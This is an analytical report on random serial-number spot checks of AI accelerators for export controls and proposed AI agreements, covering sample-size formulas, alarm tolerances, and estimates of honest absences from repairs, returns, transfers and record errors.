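# False alarms and alarm thresholds in spot checks of AI accelerators

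## What an accelerator spot check is and what counts as an alarm

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centers, such as NVIDIA's H100. The United States restricts their export, and several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would account for every large cluster of these chips. Export controls and the proposed agreements both depend on knowing whether the chips are still where their owners say they are, but inspecting every chip would take more inspectors than any government is likely to hire.

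A spot check examines a sample of chips instead of counting all of them. An operator or a state gives the inspecting body a list of serial numbers and locations, called the declared inventory. An inspector picks some of the serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. If the operator has secretly passed a large share of its chips to another user or site, which is called diversion, some of the sampled chips will very probably be missing. A few may be missing at an honest site too, because chips fail, go back to the maker, move between buildings or are recorded under the wrong number. The inspecting body has to decide in advance how many missing chips it will accept, which is called the tolerance. The tolerance has to be high enough to keep honest operators from coming under suspicion but low enough to detect diversion.

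### One check, step by step

The example here is an invented data center with 20,000 accelerators in 2,500 servers, eight to a server. The inspection procedure follows *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald 2026), a guide for officials who enforce US export controls. Before the visit, the operator sends in its export license, a statement of what the chips are for, the inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the shipping and receiving logs. It also names the employees who will accompany the inspector, so that she can check their credentials at the door.

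The inspecting body then draws 59 of the 20,000 serial numbers (the formula below explains why 59). Every chip must have the same chance of selection, and the operator must not learn the list early enough to bring chips back for the inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends short notice and random timing, partly to prevent such cover-ups.

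On arrival the inspector hands over the list, and staff take her to each position, where she reads the chip's serial number, compares it with the list and takes a photograph stamped with time and place. The 59 chips are drawn at random, so they are spread across the building, usually in 58 or 59 different servers, some of which will have to stop work while a technician opens them. In a rough estimate, Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate the site would lose 5,900 chip-days, about 0.08 percent of its yearly capacity.

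Suppose that 56 of the 59 serial numbers match. The 57th chip is two racks from its declared position because a technician moved its server in the spring. The slot for the 58th holds a chip of the same model with a different serial number, and the operator produces a return form for a failed unit. Nobody can say where the 59th is. The inspector reports three discrepancies, along with the explanations she received.

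### What the inspector reads

The tally depends on the reliability of the identifiers used, and an accelerator can carry several. The simplest is a number printed on the module that holds the chip, on the tray that holds the module, or on the server chassis. It can be read without power or software, but it is easy to copy. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that was already gone, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether equipment works and check the stickers for tampering.

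Makers often burn the serial number into the chip as well, where an inspector can read it digitally or physically (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). A digital reading takes seconds and doesn't require opening the machine, but the query normally runs on a machine the operator controls, so the operator can alter the result.

A cryptographic identity is harder to fake. The maker gives each chip a secret key, the inspector sends the chip a fresh random message, and the chip returns a signature that only the holder of the key could have produced. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and this kind of proof, which they call attestation, as confirmation. However, a failed chip or a spare on a shelf cannot sign anything. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the chip is in the box in front of the inspector, since a network connection could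 pass the message to a chip elsewhere. Somebody might also extract the key. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the H100 has such a key, but that it is unclear how well NVIDIA has secured it. They think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states.

The registry must also specify whether it lists accelerators or chassis. Listing accelerators would give the invented site 20,000 entries, and each replacement of a failed module would make one of them wrong until somebody updated it. Listing chassis would take only 2,500 entries, which ordinary repairs would not affect, but an operator could remove all eight modules from a chassis and its number would still match. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025)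 contains the most demanding text on this point. Under its draft treaty, each state would register the location, type and quantity of all AI chips in its larger clusters, with serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and would update the register at least every 90 days.

US authorities have less information than that. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, has the quantities and buyers listed in license applications and export filings. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, those records add up past shipments and do not show what is at a site today. Only Data Center Validated End Users, operators with standing authorization to receive chips, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

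### Discrepancy, alarm and finding

A discrepancy occurs when the inspector draws a single chip's serial number and cannot match it to the right chip in the declared place. The server that a technician moved in the spring produces a discrepancy, although nothing has left the building. A discrepancy is resolved if checkable evidence shows an innocent cause. The return form for the 58th chip would count as such evidence once the maker confirmed that it had received the chip.

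A spot check raises an alarm when the number of discrepancies in the whole sample exceeds the tolerance, usually written c. The invented site, with three discrepancies, passes if c = 3 but raises an alarm if c = 2. An alarm opens an inquiry and proves nothing by itself. The inquiry can end in a finding of cheating, meaning a judgment that somebody diverted chips, only if there is evidence of where the chips went or who falsified the records.

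*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for more inspections partly because officers would detect rerouted chips, whose actual location would no longer match the declared inventory. A repair or a typing error can also cause a mismatch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by treating anomalies that may have legitimate explanations as ambiguous findings, which call for clarification or closer investigation first. Shavit treats an owner's refusal to cooperate with verification as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit. This does not apply to an owner who opens the rack but is unable to show the declared chip because the wrong one is in it, though the inspector then has a discrepancy to investigate.

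A spot check can produce a false alarm, when an honest site exceeds the tolerance, or a miss, when a site that has diverted chips stays within it. The false alarm probability depends on how many chips are absent for innocent reasons. The miss probability depends on how many chips the operator has diverted, so it has to be stated for a specific number. For example, a check that almost never misses the diversion of 1,000 chips may almost always miss the diversion of 20. Baker and colleagues rated verification methods on both the probability of detection and the frequency of false alarms, because the history of arms control suggests that both affect whether states will accept a regime.

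### Who makes such checks, and who proposes them

BIS already sends officers to visit foreign buyers in what it calls end-use checks. Avellar and Grunewald class physical visits as an established, highly effective method. Because visits are also labor-intensive and costly, they think them best kept for high-risk exports. Their random sample of serial numbers is a recommendation, not a description of current BIS practice. They would let accredited private auditors share the task, though no accreditation system exists yet. The State Department runs a comparable program for arms exports, Blue Lantern, with checks before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites Blue Lantern as a model for tracking AI hardware.

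The idea of using random serial-number checks to support rules on AI dates to two closely related works from 2023. Shavit wanted governments to be able to verify that nobody had trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. In his scheme, inspectors draw a sample of chips from a directory of who owns each one. An inspector matches the serial number to confirm that she has the right chip and that the owner has not secretly resold it, then reads the chip's activity logs. Owners who do not want inspectors in their buildings could send the sampled chips to a neutral site. Shavit estimated that policing very large training runs across ten million chips worldwide would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

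Baker called these checks "diversion detection inspections". An inspector specifies a random sample of the identifiers reported at a facility, the operator gives access to those chips, and the inspector confirms that they are present. Because an operator could evade the check by always claiming to have just shipped out the requested chips, Baker also proposed a minimum time that a facility must hold chips after receiving them.

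Later proposals mostly vary the setting. Scher and Thiergart combine a registry with physical checks on "a random sample of the expected chips", which they consider technically feasible today but politically difficult. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines random audits of a chip register with a chain of custody, under which the latest recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose a version without a site visit. The authorities specify chips by serial number, and the owner must send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Failure to send a chip in time would trigger further investigation or an on-site inspection.

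None of these proposals specifies, in describing the check, how many missing chips an inspector should accept. Shavit comes close in a footnote saying that the authorities can open an investigation if a large number of one owner's chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition, but he does not define "large". Baker asks only for confidence that there are not "many" chips at undeclared locations, and adds that each part of the system should allow fewer than the whole, so that the accepted errors do not add up to too many. This limits how much diversion the system may overlook, which is separate from how many absent chips an honest operator may show in a sample. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead tries to eliminate innocent absences. States would give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and wait for approval, and a broken chip would count as working until officials had certified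 its destruction.

It is less certain whether US law sets a tolerance for missing chips. Avellar and Grunewald mention none when they describe the recordkeeping rules, the reports that Validated End Users owe, and the Chip Security Act, a bill that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 and would require location verification on exported chips. But their guide does not survey the law, so a regulation or BIS's instructions to its officers could still set one.

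### The rule under which one missing chip is an alarm

With no tolerance to apply, the simplest rule is that a single missing chip raises an alarm, so that c = 0. The inspecting body then has only the size of the sample to choose. Baker gives the formula, a variant of a longer one by Shavit:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Here n is the number of chips to draw, N is the number of declared chips, M is the number of missing chips the check should be able to catch, and p is the probability of catching at least one of them. M is a choice, and Baker sets it at the number of chips a serious violation would need, which he puts at 10,000 to 100,000 for a whole country or the world. A single site needs a smaller figure.

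If M of the N chips are gone, the probability that a random draw lands on a chip that is present is 1 − M/N, and the probability that all n draws do is (1 − M/N)^n. Setting that equal to 1 − p, the accepted chance of a miss, and solving for n gives the formula. At the invented site, suppose the inspecting body wants a 95 percent chance of catching the loss of 1,000 chips, or 5 percent of the total. Then n = log(0.05) / log(0.95) = 58.4, which rounds up to 59.

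| Chips diverted, of 20,000 | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 59 draws miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (5%) | 59 | 5% |
| 200 (1%) | 299 | 55% |
| 20 (0.1%) | 2,995 | 94% |

The number of draws needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. Fifty-nine draws would detect a 5 percent loss just as well at a site with 200,000 chips, but 5 percent of that site is 10,000 chips. To catch the loss of 1,000 there, the inspector needs 598 draws. Small diversions take many draws to find at any site, and random audits in other fields have the same limit. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the example of a data audit that selects each item with a probability of 10 percent. The audit catches at least one of fifty bad items more than 99 times in 100, but it catches a lone bad item one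 time in ten.

Baker's formula assumes the inspector can draw the same chip more than once. A real inspector does not check a chip twice, so the exact probability of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − C(N − M, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 59 draws the difference is negligible. For 20 missing chips, the exact calculation requires about 2,780 draws instead of 2,995, so the simple formula overstates the number needed.

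Assuming that the inspector recognizes every absence is a more serious error. If the operator has replaced half of the 1,000 diverted chips with convincing replicas, only 500 can show up as missing, and the chance that 59 draws find one falls from 95 to about 78 percent. Better identifiers therefore improve detection as much as a larger sample does, but they do not reduce false alarms. With c = 0, every discrepancy is an alarm, so the server that a technician moved in the spring is enough to open an inquiry, and an honest site of 20,000 chips may well have several such servers.

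## How many chips are absent from an honest site because of repair, warranty returns and transfers

An inspecting body needs an estimate of the honest absence rate, q, to choose a sensible tolerance. This is the share of declared chips that a site could not show an inspector even though none have been diverted. Published failure figures suggest that repairs and returns make q less than 1 percent at a site that gets its chips back within a month and corrects its inventory promptly. Slow repairs, returns of whole trays and late corrections can each raise q to about 2 percent, and all three together can raise it to about 8 percent. These estimates depend heavily on how long a failed chip stays away, and public data on that are poor.

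### From a fault to a replacement chip

Most faults leave the chip in its slot, so the declared inventory stays correct. The program running on the chip crashes or hangs, and the operator restarts it. *Leto* (2026), a paper on resuming AI training after hardware faults, separates these cases from failures that call for a reset, a repair or a replacement. It cites a study of 256 GPUs in which a restart alone resolved 73 percent of failures.

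If a restart does not help, the operator takes the machine out of service. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) describe Google's process in *HardwareDx*. Monitoring software takes the whole machine offline, and stress tests then run for many hours. If the machine is unhealthy, the fault is difficult to diagnose because the machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. A technician carries out the recommended repair, and the tests run again. For a faulty CPU, for example, the technician first takes the part out and reconnects it, then replaces it if the machine still fails, and then replaces the motherboard. A machine that fails too many rounds goes to expert technicians. Wen and colleagues do not publish repair times in hours, but they note that the wait for a technician is longer than the tests.

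During all of this the chips are in the building, and usually in their slots, but an inspector who relies on a digital reading may get no response from them. When machines lost contact with several GPUs at once, Google's diagnostic software recommended work on the PCIe links, which connect the GPUs to the rest of the machine, in 76 percent of cases, and on the GPUs themselves in less than 9 percent. An inspector who opened such a machine would probably have found the GPUs in place.

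A dead chip can also stay in its slot for a long time. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system at Huawei that isolates a failed accelerator and lets the others keep running. The failed chip may never rejoin the cluster, but an inspector could still read its printed serial number because it remains in the machine.

The inventory first becomes wrong when a technician swaps the failed module for a spare. The failed module goes to a storage cage, but the inventory still places it in the slot, which now holds a module that the inventory lists as a spare or does not list at all. One repair can therefore make two entries wrong. The 58th chip in the invented data center, whose slot held another serial number, is an example.

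The operator then asks the maker for a return authorization (RMA) and ships the module. If the maker repairs it, it comes back some weeks later with the same serial number, often as a spare, because another module has taken its slot. If the maker replaces it, a module with a new serial number arrives and the old number never returns. The site then has as many chips as before, so a count would find nothing wrong. A check by serial number would produce a discrepancy every time it drew the old number, until somebody deleted the entry.

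| Stage | Where the failed chip is | Place in the inventory | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, then restart | In its slot | Correct | The chip, working |
| Offline for tests | In its slot | Correct | The chip, but perhaps no digital reply |
| Reseating | Out for a short time, then back | Correct, if it returns to the same slot | Usually the chip |
| Swap from spares | In a cage on site | Old slot | Another number in the slot; the chip itself, if staff can find it |
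| Return to the maker | With a courier or the maker | Old slot | Another number in the slot and a return form |
| Repaired chip comes back | On site, often as a spare | Old slot | The chip, in the wrong place |
| Maker sends a different chip | Not coming back | Old slot | A return form and a chip that is not on the list |

The cycle does not always run in this order or work the first time. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulates failures and repairs in large clusters. In its model, a server goes to automated repair first and to a technician if that fails. Either repair can leave the fault in place, so that the server returns to work and fails again, and a wrong diagnosis can send a healthy server to the workshop. The paper also cites earlier work which found that a small share of servers causes most of the recurring failures. At a real site, then, some positions in the inventory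 will be wrong repeatedly, while most will never be wrong.

Cloud services can change which chips a customer is using without moving any hardware. In *SIGMA* (2025), Microsoft researchers describe a training cluster that ran on virtual machines, which are software copies of a computer that can move from one physical host to another. When a host failed, the cloud service moved the virtual machine to a healthy host and began repairing the old one. The customer still saw the same machine, but it was running on different chips. An inventory compiled from the customer's virtual machines would then be wrong, so the company that runs the building has to supply the list.

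### Moves, loans, storage and retirement

The reliability studies do not measure how often operators move chips between sites, lend them out or put them in storage. The effect of each on an inspection depends on what the inventory records and when the operator updates it.

Suppose an operator sends a rack of 32 chips from one site to another, and the truck takes four days. If staff update the inventory only on arrival, the first site still lists the chips during those four days, and an inspector who draws one of them will find a discrepancy. If staff instead remove the chips from the first site's list at departure and add them to the second site's list on arrival, they avoid this false alarm, but the chips are on no list for four days, which could help a diverter. An entry marked "in transit", with the origin, destination and date, avoids both problems and lets a later inspector check that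 the chips arrived.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice of planned transfers, which would give staff time to prepare such entries. If the rule also covered trips to a repair shop, a failed chip would have to stay on site for at least two weeks before it left. An inspector could see it there, although in a cage and not in its slot.

A loan differs from a move because the owner stays the same. An operator may lend a server to a research partner, or to a software company that wants to test its programs on it. The loan makes an inventory organized by location wrong from the first day, though one organized by owner stays correct. Loans can last for months, so a few may account for as many absences as a much larger number of repairs.

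Spare chips in storage are on the site, and they cause a discrepancy only if the inventory lists them somewhere else. The inspector has to go to the store room to read the label on a loose module, but a spare server in a rack is easier to check. Pattabiraman and colleagues simulate an example, with numbers chosen for illustration, in which 200 spare servers back up a working pool of 4,160. The spares run other jobs until the training job needs them.

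Retired chips are potentially the largest source of error because they do not come back. An operator may give up on a chip whose warranty has expired, scrap it, or sell it to a recycler. If nobody deletes its entry, the chip counts as absent for as long as the inventory exists, and these entries accumulate. A site that retired 1 percent of its chips a year and never deleted their entries would have 3 percent absent after three years, or 600 of the invented site's 20,000. The draft treaty would require operators to keep each broken chip until officials had certified its destruction, which takes up storage space but lets inspectors see the chip.

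### What the failure data count

People often put the failure rate of data-center GPUs at 9 percent a year. The figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 in 2024, the largest run for which a developer had published such data at the time. On a cluster of up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, a total also cited in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. Those 220 events equal 1.34 percent of the number of GPUs in 54 days, or 9.1 percent a year at the same rate.

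This extrapolation from interruptions may overstate replacements, because many of the 220 events may have ended with a restart on the same chip, and one bad chip can interrupt a run several times. It can also understate them, since a chip that fails a test between runs leaves the cluster without interrupting anything.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The rate for the Llama run works out at 3.8, with eight GPUs to a server. In the newer job, memory had become the most common cause, with 155 interruptions, while faulty GPU compute had fallen to 50. The published percentages imply a total of about 677 interruptions, which at the reported rate corresponds to about 74 days. The same extrapolation as before, from memory and compute faults alone, gives 3.2 percent a year.

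The fall from 9 to 3 percent does not prove that fewer chips left their slots. The engineers attribute the fall in compute faults partly to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". An operator that isolates suspect chips early will have fewer interruptions but may remove more chips.

Actual replacements are much rarer in the one study that counts them. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) examined Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois. Staff replaced four of its 448 A100 GPUs in 895 days (0.36 percent a year) because they would no longer start, and two of its 608 H100 GPUs in 146 days (0.82 percent a year) because of memory errors that the chips could not repair. Over those 895 days, the A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, about 3,700 per replaced chip.

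| System | Chips | Days | Events counted | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 run, 2024 | up to 16,384 | 54 | 220 interruptions (GPU or memory) | 9.1 |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | about 74 | 205 interruptions (GPU compute or memory) | 3.2 |
| B200 cluster | 504 | 55 | 17 failure events | 22 |
| Delta, A100 | 448 | 895 | 4 replacements | 0.36 |
| Delta, H100 | 608 | 146 | 2 replacements | 0.82 |

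*From Detection to Recovery*, the source of the B200 row, classified failures by the error codes that the GPU driver logged. Counting fault events of every kind on its small, new cluster gives a rate 27 times the replacement rate of Delta's H100s.

Delta recorded only two replacements, which fits any true rate between about 0.1 and 3 percent a year (a 95 percent confidence interval). Its H100s are part of a combined processor, the GH200, and may not behave like the separate modules in most AI data centers. Delta's GPUs were busy only 41 to 51 percent of the time on average, and a company that trains large models may use its chips more heavily. The most important limit for an inspector is that the counts leave out the test phase before the system opened, when errors came about ten times as often and staff replaced hardware. A new site is therefore likely to have more absent chips than an established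 one. The Microsoft cluster in *SIGMA*, which used a type of accelerator new to the market, had 5.5 disruptions a day among some 1,600 chips when it started.

Li and colleagues cite earlier work, which goes back to IBM, for the claim that 2 to 5 percent of nodes (servers, usually with several accelerators) have a hardware failure each month. Over a year that comes to 24 to 60 failures per 100 nodes. With eight chips to a node and one bad chip per failure, 3 to 7.5 percent of chips would fail in a year, but many hardware failures involve cables, memory or power supplies and do not affect the accelerators. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, a conference talk, the NVIDIA engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) remark that a 0.01 percent failure rate guarantees a failure a day among 10,000 GPUs. Read as a daily rate, this would be 3.7 percent a year, but they use the figure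 as an illustration and do not present it as a measurement.

Warranty payments might be a better guide, because they concern chips that customers have complained about. Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026) compiles them from NVIDIA's annual and quarterly reports. NVIDIA paid $81 million in warranty claims in 2024 and $894 million in 2025, including $511 million in the fourth quarter. Claims were 0.90 percent of product sales that quarter, up from 0.17 percent in the first.

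These totals are in dollars, and converting them into a number of returned chips requires the average cost of a claim. They also include gaming cards, and they compare claims on older products with rapidly growing current sales. Warranty Week attributes part of the increase to more expensive repairs. Even so, the payments show that returns can come in waves. NVIDIA's claims also rose between 2009 and 2011, after the company found that laptop GPUs it had made in 2007 and 2008 were defective. If a similar defect affected one batch of accelerators, an honest site that had bought the batch could have hundreds of chips away at once.

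The companies have better figures, but Wen and colleagues say that Google cannot publish its fault logs and maintenance records for security and confidentiality reasons. An inspecting body would therefore have to start with a removal rate between Delta's 0.4 percent and Meta's 9 percent. The only direct count of replacements supports the lower end.

### From the removal rate to the share of absent chips

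The number of failures in a year does not tell an inspector how many chips are away on the day of the visit. That also depends on how long each one stays away:

q = r × T

Here r is the number of removals per chip per year, and T is the average time, in years, during which a removed chip would cause a discrepancy. At the invented site with 20,000 chips, a removal rate of 9 percent means 1,800 removals a year, or 4.9 a day. If each chip stays away for 30 days, about 148 chips, or 0.74 percent of the inventory, are away at any time. For the same r and T, a site ten times as large would have the same q.

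The 30 days are an assumption, and none of the studies above reports how long a chip stays with its maker. The closest evidence is in *SIGMA*, where Microsoft's researchers found that outside servicing schedules were the main limit on repair time and that repairing a node often took several days. After they automated detection and testing, the remaining steps took about five hours, assuming a replacement was immediately available. Pattabiraman and colleagues assumed two hours for an automated repair and two days for a manual one, values they describe as hypothetical. All of these times are for repairs that return a machine to service. A module sent to its maker has to travel both ways and wait its turn in a workshop, so a month is plausible and three months would not be surprising.

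Availability, which many operators measure, cannot stand in for q. Cui and colleagues estimated that Delta's nodes were available more than 99 percent of the time, but a site with enough spares can get a server running again within hours while the failed module spends weeks with the maker. Its availability would be close to 100 percent even with 148 of its declared serial numbers elsewhere. Availability can also be low when few chips are absent. Only 86 percent of the accelerators in Microsoft's cluster were available in its first month, but most of the others may well have been in the same building, waiting for a test or a part.

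T is the time from when the chip leaves its declared place until it returns or the inventory stops listing it there, whichever comes first. If the maker exchanges the module, the original chip never returns, so the discrepancy ends only when staff correct the inventory. In that case, a faster exchange shortens T only if staff wait for the new chip before correcting the entry.

Correcting the register late can therefore matter as much as slow repair. If an operator updates the register every 90 days, the longest interval the draft treaty allows, a change at a random moment waits 45 days on average for the next update. If staff delete the old number at the first update after the removal, T is 45 days and q is 1.1 percent. If they first wait for the replacement, which comes after 30 days, T is 75 days and q is 1.8 percent. If the inspector drew serial numbers from a list that the operator renewed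 only twice a year, q would be about 3 percent.

Returning whole trays raises r in a similar way. In a common design, eight GPUs sit on one tray, and an operator may find it simpler to send back the tray than to remove one module. If the operator returned the full tray after every failure, seven healthy chips would leave with each faulty one, and q would rise from 0.74 to 5.9 percent. If the operator did so after one failure in five, each failure would remove an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 chips, and q would be 1.8 percent.

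| Case | Removals per 100 chips a year | Days absent (assumed) | Absent share | Chips absent, of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta A100s, replacements | 0.36 | 30 | 0.03% | 6 |
| Delta H100s, replacements | 0.82 | 30 | 0.07% | 14 |
| Later Meta job, from interruptions | 3.2 | 30 | 0.26% | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 run, from interruptions | 9 | 30 | 0.74% | 148 |
| The same, with slow vendor repair | 9 | 90 | 2.2% | 444 |
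| The same, with one failure in five taking the tray | 21.6 | 30 | 1.8% | 355 |
| The same, with updates every 90 days | 9 | 75 | 1.8% | 370 |
| Slow repair, trays and late updates together | 21.6 | 135 | 8.0% | 1,598 |

Only the removal rates in the two Delta rows are measured. The rates for the Meta jobs assume that every interruption from a GPU or its memory led to a removal, which is almost certainly too pessimistic. The share of failures that cause a whole tray to be removed is invented. The last row is close to a worst case for an honest operator, but a slow vendor, careless record-keeping and some large returns would be enough to produce it.

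Other causes of absence add to q in the same way. Suppose the invented site moves 5 percent of its chips to other buildings each year, and each move leaves the inventory wrong for 14 days. That adds 0.19 percent. Suppose it also lends out 0.5 percent of its chips each year for 90 days each, which adds another 0.12 percent. With the 0.74 percent from repairs, q is 1.05 percent, or about 210 chips, before any clerical errors. In a sample of 59, the inspector would find 0.6 discrepancies on average from these causes, so visits with one innocent discrepancy would be common.

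Transfers move whole racks at a time, so an average of 0.19 percent could mean no absences on most days and several hundred on a few. This makes false alarms harder to control than if absences were spread evenly.

Repair times also vary widely. If nine in ten failed chips come back in 10 days and the tenth takes 210, the average is 30 days, but on any given day 70 percent of the absent chips are the slow cases. An inspector should therefore not treat a long absence as suspicious merely because most repairs are quick. The slow cases are probably the difficult ones. Google's software diagnosed 94 percent of faulty H100 machines automatically, and the rest had to wait for an expert.

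An inspecting body could replace many of these assumptions with data by asking each operator when it removed and recovered chips over the past year. At a removal rate of 9 percent, the invented site would have about 1,800 such records. Even at the rates seen on Delta, it would have between 70 and 170, enough for a usable average. The data would also have to include retired chips and open returns, since an average over completed repairs leaves out the chips that have been away longest. Because these numbers would determine the operator's own tolerance, the inspecting body would need to compare them with the maker's records of returned chips.

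## How often serial-number records are wrong

An honest site with every chip in the building can still fail a check because of clerical mistakes. No operator of AI accelerators appears to have published how often its inventory is wrong. The nearest measurements are in *Veterans Affairs* (2007) and a 2008 follow-up with the same title, two audits of computer equipment at the US Department of Veterans Affairs by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Depending on the site, auditors found a wrong serial number in 0 to 15 percent of entries and could not find 1 to 28 percent of the listed items. Accelerator records are probably much better, because the chips are expensive, sit in racks and have serial numbers that can be read over a network. But an error rate of only 1 percent would add more to the absence rate at the invented data center than repairs, which contribute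 0.74 percent.

### Errors that make a present chip look missing

The simplest error is a mistyped digit, or two digits in the wrong order. The inspector finds a chip in the slot whose number almost matches the declared one. She can't ignore the difference, because chips from one shipment may have consecutive numbers, so numbers that differ in one digit can belong to two real chips. The maker's records can settle the matter if they show that no chip has the declared number, or that the chip with that number went to another customer.

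A clerk may also enter the tray's serial number instead of the module's. The module's number then looks completely different from the declared one, but the inspector can find the declared number on the tray. A clerk who makes this mistake is likely to repeat it throughout a delivery, so hundreds of entries may be wrong for the same reason.

If a clerk copies an inventory row and forgets to change the serial number, two entries have the same number. An inspector who draws that number and looks for the chip will find it, record a match, and miss the error. If she instead draws an entry with its rack and slot, she may go to the copied entry's slot and find a chip whose serial number is not on the list. Sorting the inventory by serial number before the visit reveals every duplicate and every blank.

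An entry can also have the right serial number but the wrong location. Staff can usually find a chip that is in another room, but a chip listed at the wrong site is harder to explain because staff there may never have heard of it. Someone then has to look for it at the other site.

| Record error | What the inspector finds in the declared slot | Is there an unlisted chip on the site? |
|---|---|---|
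| Mistyped or transposed digits | A chip with a similar number | Yes, in that slot |
| Tray's number entered for the module | A chip with a different number; the declared number is on the tray | Yes, in that slot |
| One number entered for two chips | In one of the two slots, a chip with another number | Yes, in that slot |
| One chip entered twice, at its old and new positions | At the old position, an empty slot or another listed chip | No |
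| Wrong room or site | An empty slot or another listed chip | No, but the chip is elsewhere |
| Swap after a repair never entered | A spare | Yes, if the inventory did not list the spare |
| Scrapped chip never deleted | An empty slot or a newer chip | Only if nobody entered the newer chip |
| Diversion | An empty slot, a replica or a substitute | Not unless the operator supplied one |

### The surplus test

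Most typing errors leave a chip on the site that matches no entry, while the removal of a chip normally leaves nothing. An inspector can therefore compare the entries without a chip to the chips without an entry. If m is the number of entries that match no chip and u is the number of chips that match no entry, then

declared chips − chips present = m − u

Suppose a clerk at the hypothetical site has mistyped 100 of the 20,000 serial numbers. Then m and u are both 100, though no chips are missing. If the operator also diverts 100 correctly listed chips, m rises to 200, u stays at 100, and the site is 100 chips short.

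The usual spot check measures only m, because the inspector starts from the list. To measure u, she has to start from the racks, pick slots at random and look up the numbers she finds. Auditors call this a completeness test. GAO did a few of these tests in 2008 and found three devices that were on other units' lists and one that was on no list.

Two random samples give only a rough estimate of the shortfall. With 300 draws from the list, 300 from the racks and an error rate of about 1 percent in each direction, the estimate for the invented site would be uncertain by about 320 chips either way, which is too imprecise to detect the diversion of 200 chips. It is more useful to apply the test to each discrepancy separately, by checking what is in the slot of any chip that the inspector cannot find. This takes much less work, since she is already at the slot.

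Matching each missing entry to a particular unlisted chip also avoids relying on totals, which can agree by accident. At the department that GAO audited, staff bought computers with government payment cards and often did not tell the property office, so the buildings contained unlisted equipment. If an AI company failed to record a delivery of 100 accelerators, it could lose 100 listed ones and the total would still match its records.

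The lack of a matching surplus chip doesn't prove diversion, because the entry may be for a chip that was scrapped. A surplus chip doesn't prove honesty either, because the operator may have put it there to fill the gap. It counts as evidence of honesty only if it works, is the declared model and has a delivery record.

### Error rates at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and pays benefits for US veterans. In the 2007 audit, GAO randomly sampled 804 of 53,299 listed items at three VA hospitals and the headquarters. The auditors tried to find each item and checked its identifying details and location against the inventory. They could not find 123 items, or 15 percent of those sampled. The percentages in the table are weighted estimates for each site's whole inventory, so they differ slightly from the raw sample percentages.

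| Site and year | Items listed | Not found | Wrong serial number | Wrong location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2007 | 8,728 | 28% | 6% | 57% |
| Indianapolis, 2007 | 7,614 | 6% | 0% | 23% |
| San Diego, 2007 | 11,604 | 10% | 1% | 53% |
| Headquarters, 2007 | 25,353 | 11% | 2% | 44% |
| North Texas, 2008 | 12,172 | 6% | 1% | 46% |
| Boston, 2008 | 15,706 | 3% | 15% | 17% |
| Puget Sound, 2008 | 11,474 | 1% | 3% | 14% |
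| Headquarters, 2008 | 34,735 | 12% | 1% | 33% |

The samples were small, so the estimates are rough. The 15 percent for Boston, for example, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 8 to 24 percent.

Wrong locations were more common than missing items in all eight tests. An inspector who looked only in the declared place would therefore have recorded many more discrepancies than the "not found" column lists, but searching the building would have resolved most of the extra ones.

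The 2008 results are worrying because GAO could not find 50 of the sampled items even though the VA had just counted its computer equipment across the whole department. GAO had also removed items already known to be missing from the lists before drawing its samples. Either the 50 items had disappeared within a few months, or the VA's staff had ticked off equipment that was not there. A thorough count may therefore correct an inventory only partly, or only for a short time.

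The serial-number field was blank for 59 percent of the items in North Texas and 17 percent in Boston, but for only 1 percent at the other two sites. The items with blank fields had barcode labels, but GAO did not consider a label sufficient identification because people can remove and replace it.

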